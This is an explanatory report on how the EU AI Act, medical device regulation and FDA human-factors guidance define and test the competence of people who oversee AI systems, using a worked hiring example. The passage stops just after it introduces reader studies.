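# How regulations define the competence a human overseer of AI must have

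## What a competence rule for an AI overseer has to specify

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to watch an AI system or review its outputs, with the power to reject those outputs or stop the system. Lawmakers and regulators in several fields now require such an overseer. The European Union's AI Act does so for hiring, credit scoring and other uses it classes as high-risk, and related ideas appear in medical device rules, supervisory guidance for banks and government rules for buying software. Many of these texts also require the person to be competent. The AI Act, for example, calls for "the necessary competence, training and authority". It is much less clear what an overseer would have to know or be able to do to meet such a requirement.

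*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring case in which applicants record videos of themselves answering interview questions. One program transcribes the answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person from 0 to 100 per cent fit. A hiring manager decides whom to invite to an in-person interview and may ignore the score. Poor audio is known to cause transcription errors, which get worse if the applicant's first language is not English and can lower the score.

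Suppose an applicant with a cheap microphone and a strong accent gives good answers but scores 41. What does the manager need in order to catch the mistake?

### Knowledge of the task and of the system

The manager has to know the job and what a good answer to the questions sounds like. Otherwise, watching the video achieves nothing, because the manager has no judgement of their own to compare with the score. A rule may need to include this requirement, obvious as it seems, because recruiters are handing parts of this work to AI. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025. Generative AI was often writing the job description, the interview questions and the scoring rubric, and then summarising the candidates. A recruiter who checks an AI summary against an AI-written rubric is using little independent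 knowledge. Surati and colleagues also found signs of deskilling, which were worst among junior recruiters.

An excellent judge of applicants can still lack knowledge of the system. Here the manager has to know that the score depends on a transcript and that bad audio causes errors in the transcript. Gaube and colleagues give their manager a warning tool that tracks audio quality and word error rates. They also note that an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The tool can supply the information and draw attention to it. But a manager who does not know that a high word error rate affects the score will attribute the 41 to the applicant.

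### Automation bias

A manager can know all of this and still reject the applicant because the screen shows 41. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers first described in aviation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* separates two kinds of error that come from relying too much on a machine. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The manager would make the first by rejecting the applicant because of the 41, and the second by leaving the video unopened because no audio warning appeared, and so missing the bad transcript.

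Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that deference to a machine can interfere with a person's duty to exercise judgement. They call the bias weak when someone follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that was easy to reach, and strong when someone knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. A rule requiring managers to watch every video would address the weak bias of a manager who never opens them, but not the strong bias of one who watches, hears good answers and still goes with the system's 41.

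Expertise helps overseers catch an AI's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, who still got more than half of those cases wrong.

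The evidence from hiring is less encouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two qualified candidates were white, two were from one other racial group, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, to check attention. Without AI recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, people favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted their choices towards them. Previous hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring made no significant difference, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis of self-reported data. The participants also came from an online panel, not from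 recruiting firms.

On automation bias, Article 14 of the AI Act goes no further than awareness, which is hard to check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that awareness is an internal state and that a single decision will rarely show whether bias was at work. It also warns that an overseer who has heard a lot about automation bias may start overruling sound outputs. Explaining outputs to the overseer often fails to improve decisions, according to the research review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025). The review also found that more effort spent on verification reduces complacency. However, verification takes time, and the manager does not control how much time is available.

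### Authority, independence, time and support

Knowledge and awareness are qualities of the overseer, while authority, independence, time and support come mostly from the employer, who can take them away without making the overseer any less able.

Authority is the recognised power to reject an output, change a decision or stop the system. The manager in the hiring case can set aside an individual score but cannot switch the scoring off; a technician and a compliance officer can. If the transcription fault affects a hundred applicants, the manager can only reassess them one at a time and report the problem. A manager who could not even set aside a score would be unable to correct any error they spotted. Lack of authority may also weaken the checking itself. In an experiment built around a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable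 and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This finding concerns how people felt, not what they knew, but people who feel this way would probably not keep checking carefully.

An overseer's formal authority to override an AI system can also be weak in practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding if they expect trouble justifying their overrides.

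The same paper's hiring example shows why independence matters. An HR manager must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict, and the manager's performance review probably depends on the second. Bank supervisors treat this kind of independence as part of "effective challenge". In a more ordinary sense, independence also means forming one's own judgement. A person who sees the score of 41 first tends to notice whatever fits it, so a manager might do better to watch the video and form a view before the score appears.

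The time an overseer needs is easy to calculate, but a rule can easily omit it. If 300 applicants each record 20 minutes of video, watching all of it takes 100 hours. A manager who has only an afternoon will read the scores instead. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues about sending candidates approved by an AI agent to interview "almost blindly" while still feeling in control. Others described company targets for using more AI. Support covers the overseer's other needs, including the warning tool, a technician who answers the phone, and a superior who does not treat every override as a delay.

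Sterz and colleagues define an overseer as effective if and only if they meet four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through, which a bored or exhausted person may not manage. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the definition. A competent person is more likely to meet the conditions, and an incompetent one probably won't, but competence does not guarantee them. For example, a recruiter with twenty years' experience and no power to override the system is competent but ineffective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight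 of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds advice on designing the work so that people are motivated to do it well. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" open because contexts differ. That is reasonable in a definition, but an inspector could not enforce it as it stands.

### Operators, reviewers and validators

Rules often speak of "the" overseer as if there were one job. There are at least three, and they call for different abilities.

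| Role | In the hiring case | Main power | Main ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator: watches the system run | A member of staff who monitors the scoring and its warnings | Halt the run | Sustained attention; knowing what normal operation looks like |
| Reviewer: decides individual cases | The hiring manager | Set a score aside and assess the applicant afresh | Knowing the job; knowing when a score is unreliable |
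| Validator: judges the system as a whole | The technician and the compliance officer | Stop the system or send it back for repair | Statistics; discrimination law |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clear way to tell a reviewer from an operator. The process waits for a reviewer, such as a manager who must sign off every rejection, but continues by default unless an operator intervenes. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for the operator's role, because someone who has to click "approve" to keep the process moving is part of that process and can click without judging anything. Most people would still call a careful reviewer an overseer, and Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles. But they are right that a compulsory click is no evidence of oversight. Where one person does hold both roles, they recommend adding another overseer, with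 more distance, at a different level of the organisation.

A rule about reviewers is most likely to leave out the validator's job. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the four qualified résumés were of roughly equal quality, which made almost any single choice among them defensible. The racial skew appeared only across many choices, so a reviewer could be excellent at judging résumés and never see it.

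Validators can also find it hard to judge fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider (the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market) that sets a fairness threshold under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30. The ratio is 75%, so the system misses the threshold. One more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal. Validators cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the result is unfair, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics of this kind.

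Adding people creates a further risk that each overseer might leave a problem to another. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they wrote down who did what in their hiring case, which had two designated overseers.

### What makes a requirement testable

A competence requirement is testable if it names an observable performance, a pass mark, an assessor and a consequence of failing. For example, the hiring manager might have to review 40 recorded interviews and their scores. Ten of the scores are wrong because of bad transcription, and the assessor knows which ones. Known wrong outputs placed among real ones are called seeded errors. The manager must catch at least eight of the ten and may overturn no more than three of the 30 correct scores. Somebody outside the hiring department sets and marks the test. A manager who fails does not review scores again until they pass.

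The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the test needs a limit on overturning sound scores, because without one a manager who rejected everything would pass. An operator would need a different test, perhaps of whether they halt a faulty run in time, and a validator would need yet another.

Other rules check only inputs, such as eight hours of training, a job title or a signature on a form. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what an auditor's checklist might contain, such as whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much. An auditor can verify that in minutes, at low cost and in the same way at every company, but learns only that the training took place, not whether the manager would catch the 41. In the mammogram study, seniority did predict better performance,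 but a rule that accepted seniority as proof of competence would still have passed people who were wrong more often than right when the machine was wrong.

Many requirements fall somewhere in between. A duty to ensure that overseers can "correctly interpret" an output names something they must be able to do, but it doesn't specify how often they must be correct, who checks, or what happens if they are wrong. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible.

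They also acknowledge the difficulties of real tests. Someone trained in experiments on people has to design them, results from one workplace may not apply to the next, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test when the software or the staff change. A test with seeded errors also needs errors that everyone agrees are errors. A garbled transcript qualifies, but an unfair shortlist often does not, so it is hard to see what the pass mark would measure for that part of the manager's job.

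## The EU AI Act: duties divided between the maker and the user of a system

The AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between a system's provider and its deployer because they may be different companies. A hiring manager, for example, usually uses scoring software made by another company. The provider must make it possible for a person to oversee the system, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must choose that person. These duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

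Suppose a software firm sells the video-interview system described earlier to a retailer. The firm is the provider, the retailer is the deployer, and the retailer's hiring manager is the overseer. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the provisions that matter most to this manager kept their wording.

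### What the provider must assume, build and explain

Article 9 requires the software firm to identify the system's risks, remove those it can through design and control the rest. Under Article 9(5) it must consider how much technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect a deployer to have, and where the deployer will probably use the system. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So the firm should ask whether a typical hiring manager knows that the score depends on a transcript, though it does not have to find out what this retailer's managers know. If most managers would not know this, the firm could redesign the screen, add an audio warning or offer a short course.

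Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. In the hiring case, this includes the effect of bad audio on scores.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. The manager has to know whether "41 per cent fit" is a probability of success in the job or a measure of similarity to earlier applicants.
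- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

Points (d) and (e) are powers, which the firm can largely provide with two buttons. Points (a) to (c) depend on the manager's own understanding and awareness, which the firm cannot control. The word "enabled" reflects this limit, so if the firm clearly explains the score and the manager never reads the explanation, the firm has probably done its duty.

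Some oversight measures can't be built into software. Article 14(3) lets the provider identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that someone must watch the video whenever the word error rate is high. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe both these measures and the built-in ones. The instructions must also give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. This information would include how a strong accent affects the transcript.

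The instructions can only be as good as the provider's own information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of an Italian bank on a compliance checklist for a recruitment system. The system uses another company's general-purpose AI model to read CVs, score applicants and shortlist them, and HR staff make the final decision. The firm that builds such a system is responsible for its compliance, but may not be able to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to have a written agreement on information and technical access, but this helps only if the developer has the relevant facts and will share them. Punzi and colleagues warn that deployers may struggle to oversee the system when the provider lacks these details. If the software firm in the video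 case had bought in its transcription model, it might not know how error rates vary between accents, and so could not tell the manager.

### Who does what, and which documents result

With the instructions in hand, the retailer has to appoint somebody. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and must also give them the support they need. The whole sequence looks like this:

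| Provision | Who must act | In the hiring case | Resulting document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 9(5) | Software firm | Considers what hiring managers probably know about transcripts and scores | Risk management records |
| Article 14 | Software firm | Builds the audio warning, a way to set a score aside and a way to stop the scoring | Technical documentation |
| Article 13 | Software firm | Explains accuracy, known causes of error and the oversight measures | Instructions for use |
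| Article 26(2) | Retailer | Assigns the hiring manager and supplies training, authority and support | None prescribed |
| Article 26(5) and (6) | Retailer | Monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Logs, and reports of any risk or serious incident |
| Article 26(7) and (11) | Retailer | Informs affected workers, their representatives and the applicants | Notices |

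The fourth row has a gap because the software firm has to document its assumptions about overseers, but Article 26 does not require the retailer to record why it thought this manager was competent, such as with an appointment letter or test result. A careful retailer would keep such records anyway, since an inspector might ask for them.

Article 27 requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, including a description of how they will implement human oversight. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and certain insurance decisions. A public hospital that bought the interview system would have to complete an assessment, but the retailer would not. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026,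 the European Commission invites comments on a draft questionnaire for the assessment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version and notify a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. The authority will then have a description of the oversight, but a hospital can describe its arrangements fully without showing that its overseers can catch an error.

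One organisation can also have both sets of duties. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A retailer that set up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could become the provider of a recruitment system. It would have to predict what its own managers would know, design the oversight measures and write the instructions, probably without anyone on its staff who had done so before.

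### "Necessary" has no stated measure

Article 3 of the Act defines more than 60 terms, including AI literacy but not competence or support. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page condenses the duty to "competent human oversight" without defining competence.

The most sensible reading of "necessary" competence is the competence needed to perform the tasks in Article 14(4) and any oversight measures in the provider's instructions. This reading rules out some appointments. A manager who has not been told that the score comes from a transcript cannot interpret it correctly and so lacks the necessary training. But the reading doesn't settle whether a manager who catches six bad transcripts out of ten is competent, or whether the manager must catch nine.

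Article 26(3) gives the deployer more discretion by preserving its freedom to organise its own resources and activities. The retailer can appoint one manager or five, use the software firm's training video or hire a psychologist, and allow two minutes or ten for each applicant. But it must use this freedom to implement the measures the provider has indicated, and Article 26(1) separately requires it to follow the instructions for use.

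This allows the provider to set a real standard. The software firm could state in its instructions that only people who have passed a test on 40 recorded interviews may review scores. A retailer that ignored this would have a weak defence, although it could argue that Article 26(3) leaves staffing decisions to the deployer. But the firm has little reason to set such a standard, because demanding instructions make the product harder to sell, whereas a line such as "for use by trained HR professionals" has no such drawback and helps to shift the blame if something goes wrong.

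These duties are also somewhat circular. The firm designs the system around the knowledge it expects the retailer's staff to have, and the retailer picks staff to suit the system it has received. Each can believe in good faith that the other has dealt with the difficult part of ensuring competent oversight.

Article 26(2) also omits two conditions that an overseer needs, time and independence, though it includes authority and support. A regulator could reasonably treat time as a form of support, but independence would be harder to find in the text. That omission matters because managers may be penalised for using their authority. In an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while the surrounding arrangements penalise that person.

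The Act is more specific about the expertise of people other than overseers. Notified bodies, the organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale, must have staff who have experience with data and the relevant types of AI system, and who know the Act's technical requirements. The authorities that supervise those bodies need expertise in fields such as information technology and law. These provisions name subjects, although they also set no minimum level of knowledge. No similar provision specifies whether the retailer's overseer should know about recruitment, statistics or discrimination law.

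### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act specifies how many people must check an output for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Such systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, a camera at a stadium entrance might match a visitor's face to a photograph on a list of banned supporters. Where the law allows such a system, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the person operating the system to be one of them.

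How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" is interpreted, since the Act does not define it. If each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm a false match in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 40%. The true figure is probably between the two, because even checkers in different rooms see the same pair of faces and the same suggestion from the system.

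The system's logs must identify the people who verified a match. An inspector can therefore count them, but a name in a log is weak evidence that the person checked the match. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, covering fields where remote identification is especially useful to the authorities and a false match can be especially harmful. Even when the exception applies, police must not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of a remote identification system, and Article 26(2) still requires whoever oversees the system to be competent.

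### AI literacy after the 2026 amendments

Article 4 applies much more widely than the rules on high-risk systems. It covers staff who operate or use AI on behalf of any provider or deployer, including a shop assistant who drafts emails with a chatbot. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

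The original Article 4 obliged organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among these people. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations must still take account of people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and of the context of use, but the new text adds that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) takes this to mean that organisations should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify anyone's competence.

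As worded, the new Article 4 would not let the retailer excuse a manager who doesn't understand the scores. The disclaimer begins with "This obligation", which refers to the duty in Article 4, and the amendments did not change Article 26(2). Lewis Silkin also notes that deployers of high-risk systems remain subject to its more specific requirements.

Recital 91 supports the same conclusion, stating that deployers should ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", and the training and authority to do the job properly. An organisation that need not guarantee any level of AI literacy for the shop assistant therefore still has to ensure an adequate level for the hiring manager.

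A general awareness course should not count as adequate for the retailer's overseers, because Article 26(2) concerns the particular people who oversee a particular system, and a general course may never mention transcripts. But since the amendment, the retailer could argue more easily that such a course is adequate for everybody. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. Before the amendment, a lawyer could have argued that "adequate" in the recital meant at least the "sufficient level" in Article 4. The amendment removed that phrase, and the definition of AI literacy contains no level to replace it, so authorities have lost one of the few words they could have used to say how much literacy is enough.

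Another weakness of the recital predates the amendment. It singles out AI literacy as a component of competence but does not mention knowledge of the task. A manager could understand language models very well without knowing what makes a good shop supervisor.

### When the duties apply

The change to Article 4 matters more in the short term, because Article 26(2) does not apply yet. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the softened literacy duty is the main provision in the Act on what the retailer's hiring manager should know.

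Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that Annex III systems already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk obligations only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. If the software firm launches its product in November 2027 and leaves it essentially unchanged, the retailer may never have to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. A substantial modification is, roughly, an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, so routine updates may not count. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not been substantially modified.

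### The duty to suspend use, and the fines

Once Article 26 applies, the retailer will have to monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. A manager who notices that applicants with foreign accents keep getting garbled transcripts and low scores may have found such a risk, since the fault could amount to discrimination. If the fault has already led to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, it may also be a "serious incident", which the retailer must report immediately.

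The legal duty to suspend falls on the retailer, not the manager. But the retailer will often depend on the manager to find the problem, so this safeguard can also fail if the manager is incompetent. If no one understands why the scores are low, the retailer has no reason to suspend the system. This gives companies an incentive to tolerate poor overseers, who will find fewer faults and so cause fewer interruptions. An authority could answer that such a company has failed to monitor the system or to appoint competent people, but the authority would first have to discover the fault itself.

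If EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial institution, Article 26(5) treats compliance with those rules as compliance with the monitoring duty. This concession does not extend to Article 26(2), so a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must still assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The text is less clear about whether the concession covers suspension, which is a different act from monitoring but appears in the same paragraph, so it is safer for a bank to assume that it does not.

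The 2024 version of Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for deployers that breach their obligations under Article 26. The same ceiling applies to providers that breach their main duties. For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts. According to Orrick, the 2026 amendments extended tailored penalty caps to somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a financial limit. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million.

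Article 99 as adopted sets no specific fine for breaching the AI literacy duty in Article 4, although member states can set their own penalties. This is another reason to distinguish that duty from the oversight duty, which carries a heavy fine. A retailer that describes its oversight training as an AI literacy programme may be treating the oversight duty as the lighter of the two.

### The guidelines that have yet to appear

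The Commission could clarify what "necessary" means. Article 96(1)(a) requires it to develop guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the rules on oversight. The provision sets no deadline for these guidelines, although guidelines on how the Act fits with certain product safety laws are due by 1 August 2027.

The Commission's guidance so far addresses the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk. It released a draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The draft is 167 pages long, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), and the consultation on it closed on 23 June. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) expressly leave the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers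 and deployers, to later guidelines. The draft therefore gives the retailer detailed help in deciding whether its interview software is high-risk, but not whether its manager is competent to oversee it.

McClune complained in mid-November 2026 that nobody says exactly how to provide a competent human in the loop or how to enforce the requirement. The point about enforcement goes too far, since the Act provides for authorities and fines, but the first point is fair, because a European standard on human oversight exists only in draft. The amended Article 4 requires the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, to adopt recommendations on AI literacy that take account of European competence frameworks. Member states compared their experience of AI literacy at the Board's meeting on 18 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The recommendations might describe useful levels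 of knowledge, but they would concern literacy in general and would not bind anyone who appoints an overseer.

### How far the requirement is testable

Of the four elements of a testable requirement, the one the Act comes closest to supplying is an observable performance. An assessor could watch a manager correctly interpret a score, detect an anomaly or override an output, but could not directly observe whether the manager remains aware of automation bias. Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable these performances. The requirement that the manager be capable of them comes only from reading Article 14(4) together with Article 26(2).

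The Act sets no pass mark for overseers, although it does require thresholds for the systems themselves. Under Article 9(8), providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. The software firm must therefore decide before testing how accurate its scoring has to be, but the retailer need not decide how many of the system's errors its manager has to catch. The retailer could set a figure voluntarily. The Act also lets member states keep or adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, including through collective agreements, so a trade union could try to negotiate a minimum catch rate for the people overseeing systems that assess its members.

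The retailer chooses the manager and is also the first to judge whether that choice was good enough. The assessment that a system must pass before sale covers the product and its design, not the staff of a future customer. A market surveillance authority may investigate later, perhaps because a rejected applicant complains. For some systems the Commission's AI Office takes that role, chiefly where one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. But the applicant would have trouble knowing what to complain about. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision, but not a right to know how the employer trained the person who reviewed their score.

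If a manager misses obvious errors, any penalty falls on the retailer. The Act does not require the manager to retrain, pass a new test or stop reviewing scores. To impose a fine, an authority would have to show that the manager lacked the "necessary" competence, and the retailer could respond by citing a training certificate and its freedom to organise its own resources. Article 77 allows the responsible public body to request technical testing of a system if documents are not enough to establish whether it has infringed fundamental rights, but the Act has no corresponding procedure for testing the overseer.

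## Medical devices: testing the product with its intended users

Medical device law addresses the user's competence before anyone buys the product. The manufacturer defines the intended user, the kind of person for whom it designs and tests the device, and must then show that such people can use the device safely. The AI Act requires a deployer to find a competent overseer, whereas device law mainly requires that the product suit the people likely to use it.

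Some software marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores each for the likelihood of cancer. Its manufacturer might define the intended user as a radiologist, who can accept or dismiss each mark and so acts as the overseer. The manufacturer recruits some radiologists, tests the software with them and submits the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or, in Europe, to a notified body. The radiologists at the hospitals that later buy the software usually take no part in the testing.

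### How a manufacturer defines the user

Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sets out its safety requirements. Section 5 requires manufacturers trying to reduce use errors to consider the intended users' technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and the environment in which they will work. Article 9(5) of the AI Act has similar wording about deployers. Section 23 of the annex requires instructions that suit the user's knowledge and training and state any special training or qualifications the user needs.

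Unlike the software firm in the hiring example, a device manufacturer has a reason to take this definition seriously, because a broader one lets it sell to more customers but requires more evidence. To sell its mammogram software to general practitioners as well as radiologists, for example, it has to show that general practitioners can use it safely.

A narrow definition of the intended users is easier to support, but someone has to make hospitals follow it. The Medical Device Regulation mostly binds manufacturers and sellers, and leaves much of the control over users to national law. Germany, for example, allows only people with the necessary training, or knowledge and experience, to use a device. In the United States, separate federal rules set qualifications for doctors who interpret mammograms.

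Manufacturers commonly follow the international standard IEC 62366-1, which the consultancy Johner Institute lists among the usability standards that the FDA recognises. It requires them to describe the users and the place of use, work out which mistakes could cause harm, try out early designs, and then evaluate the finished product with representative users. The standard doesn't set a level of ability that users must have or a number of people to test.

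### What happens in a usability test

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment, is more specific. It recommends a final "validation test" covering every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For the mammogram software, one such task might be noticing that the program failed to process an image. A radiologist who took the absence of marks to mean that the software had found nothing could miss a cancer.

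The manufacturer decides in advance what counts as success in each task. Participants then use the final version of the device in realistic conditions, as independently as possible. They may consult the instructions, but nobody tells them to. The testers record errors and close calls, and afterwards ask each participant how the errors happened. They also ask open-ended questions to check knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour, such as knowing when not to use a device. The manufacturer's own employees should not normally take part.

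Participants should receive about the same training as real users, which means no training if most users will get none. The FDA also wants a gap between training and testing, which may be an hour or several days, because a radiologist who passes immediately after a course may forget what they learned by the following week.

Training is also one of the FDA's less preferred remedies. A manufacturer should first try to remove a hazard through design, then add protective measures such as alerts, and only then rely on instructions and training. If participants make errors in critical tasks and the manufacturer proposes "additional training", it has to supply data showing that the training would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

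### What 15 participants can show

The FDA's general minimum is 15 participants for each distinct group of users. If radiologists and general practitioners would use the mammogram software differently, the manufacturer needs at least 15 of each.

Suppose a problem affects a fraction *p* of intended users, and the 15 participants are a random sample of them. Each participant avoids the problem with probability 1 − *p*, so all 15 avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁵, and the probability of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵. For a problem affecting 10% of users, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%.

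| Share of users affected | Probability that the problem appears at least once among 15 |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

A test of this size will probably expose common problems but miss rare ones. Even if all 15 participants succeed, a problem could still affect up to 18% of users, at the usual 95% confidence level. A manufacturer would need 299 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of users. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume a random sample of the profession, which volunteers for a usability test seldom are.

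The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse the results qualitatively, looking for the cause of each error and a design change that would prevent it, rather than use 15 people to measure an error rate. This makes the test stricter than its size suggests. If one radiologist in 15 overlooks the failed image, the 93% success rate isn't enough. The manufacturer has to improve the design, or show that reducing the risk further isn't practical and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

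The same arithmetic applies to automation bias. If 40% of radiologists would accept a particular wrong mark, a test with 15 participants that included the mark would almost certainly find at least one who accepted it (1 − 0.6¹⁵ is over 99.9%). But the test would give only a rough estimate of the rate, since six acceptances among 15 participants would be compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 68%.

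But the test may not include a wrong mark. The FDA designed it to find errors that the user interface causes, for example by putting a warning in the wrong place. A radiologist who understands what a false mark means and agrees with it has had no trouble with the interface. A manufacturer could treat detecting wrong outputs as a critical task, and for AI it probably should, but the general guidance doesn't single this task out.

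Under a newer FDA guidance document, the human factors information a manufacturer must submit depends heavily on the device's interface. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explain three categories of submission, which the agency began to apply on 1 August 2026. Only the highest category calls for a full report with a validation test. In one of their examples, a manufacturer changes the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract but leaves the interface, users, training and labelling alone. The manufacturer then needs only a short statement and summary, with no new user test.

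That is sensible if the only concern is whether doctors can operate the interface, but a new algorithm may also make different mistakes. Doctors who had learned that the old version missed flat lesions would have to learn what the new one misses, even though the screen looked the same. The FDA can still examine the algorithm's accuracy separately, but data on the software alone don't show whether doctors catch its new errors.

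Even when a change affects a critical task, a manufacturer can consider submitting a reasoned case, with objective evidence that its existing safeguards still work, instead of running a new test (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*).

### Reader studies

Reader studies come closer to testing an overseer's judgement. Clinicians, the "readers", judge the same cases with and without the AI, and researchers compare the readers' answers with a reference such as a biopsy result. The AI will be wrong about some cases, so readers also have a chance to reject bad advice.

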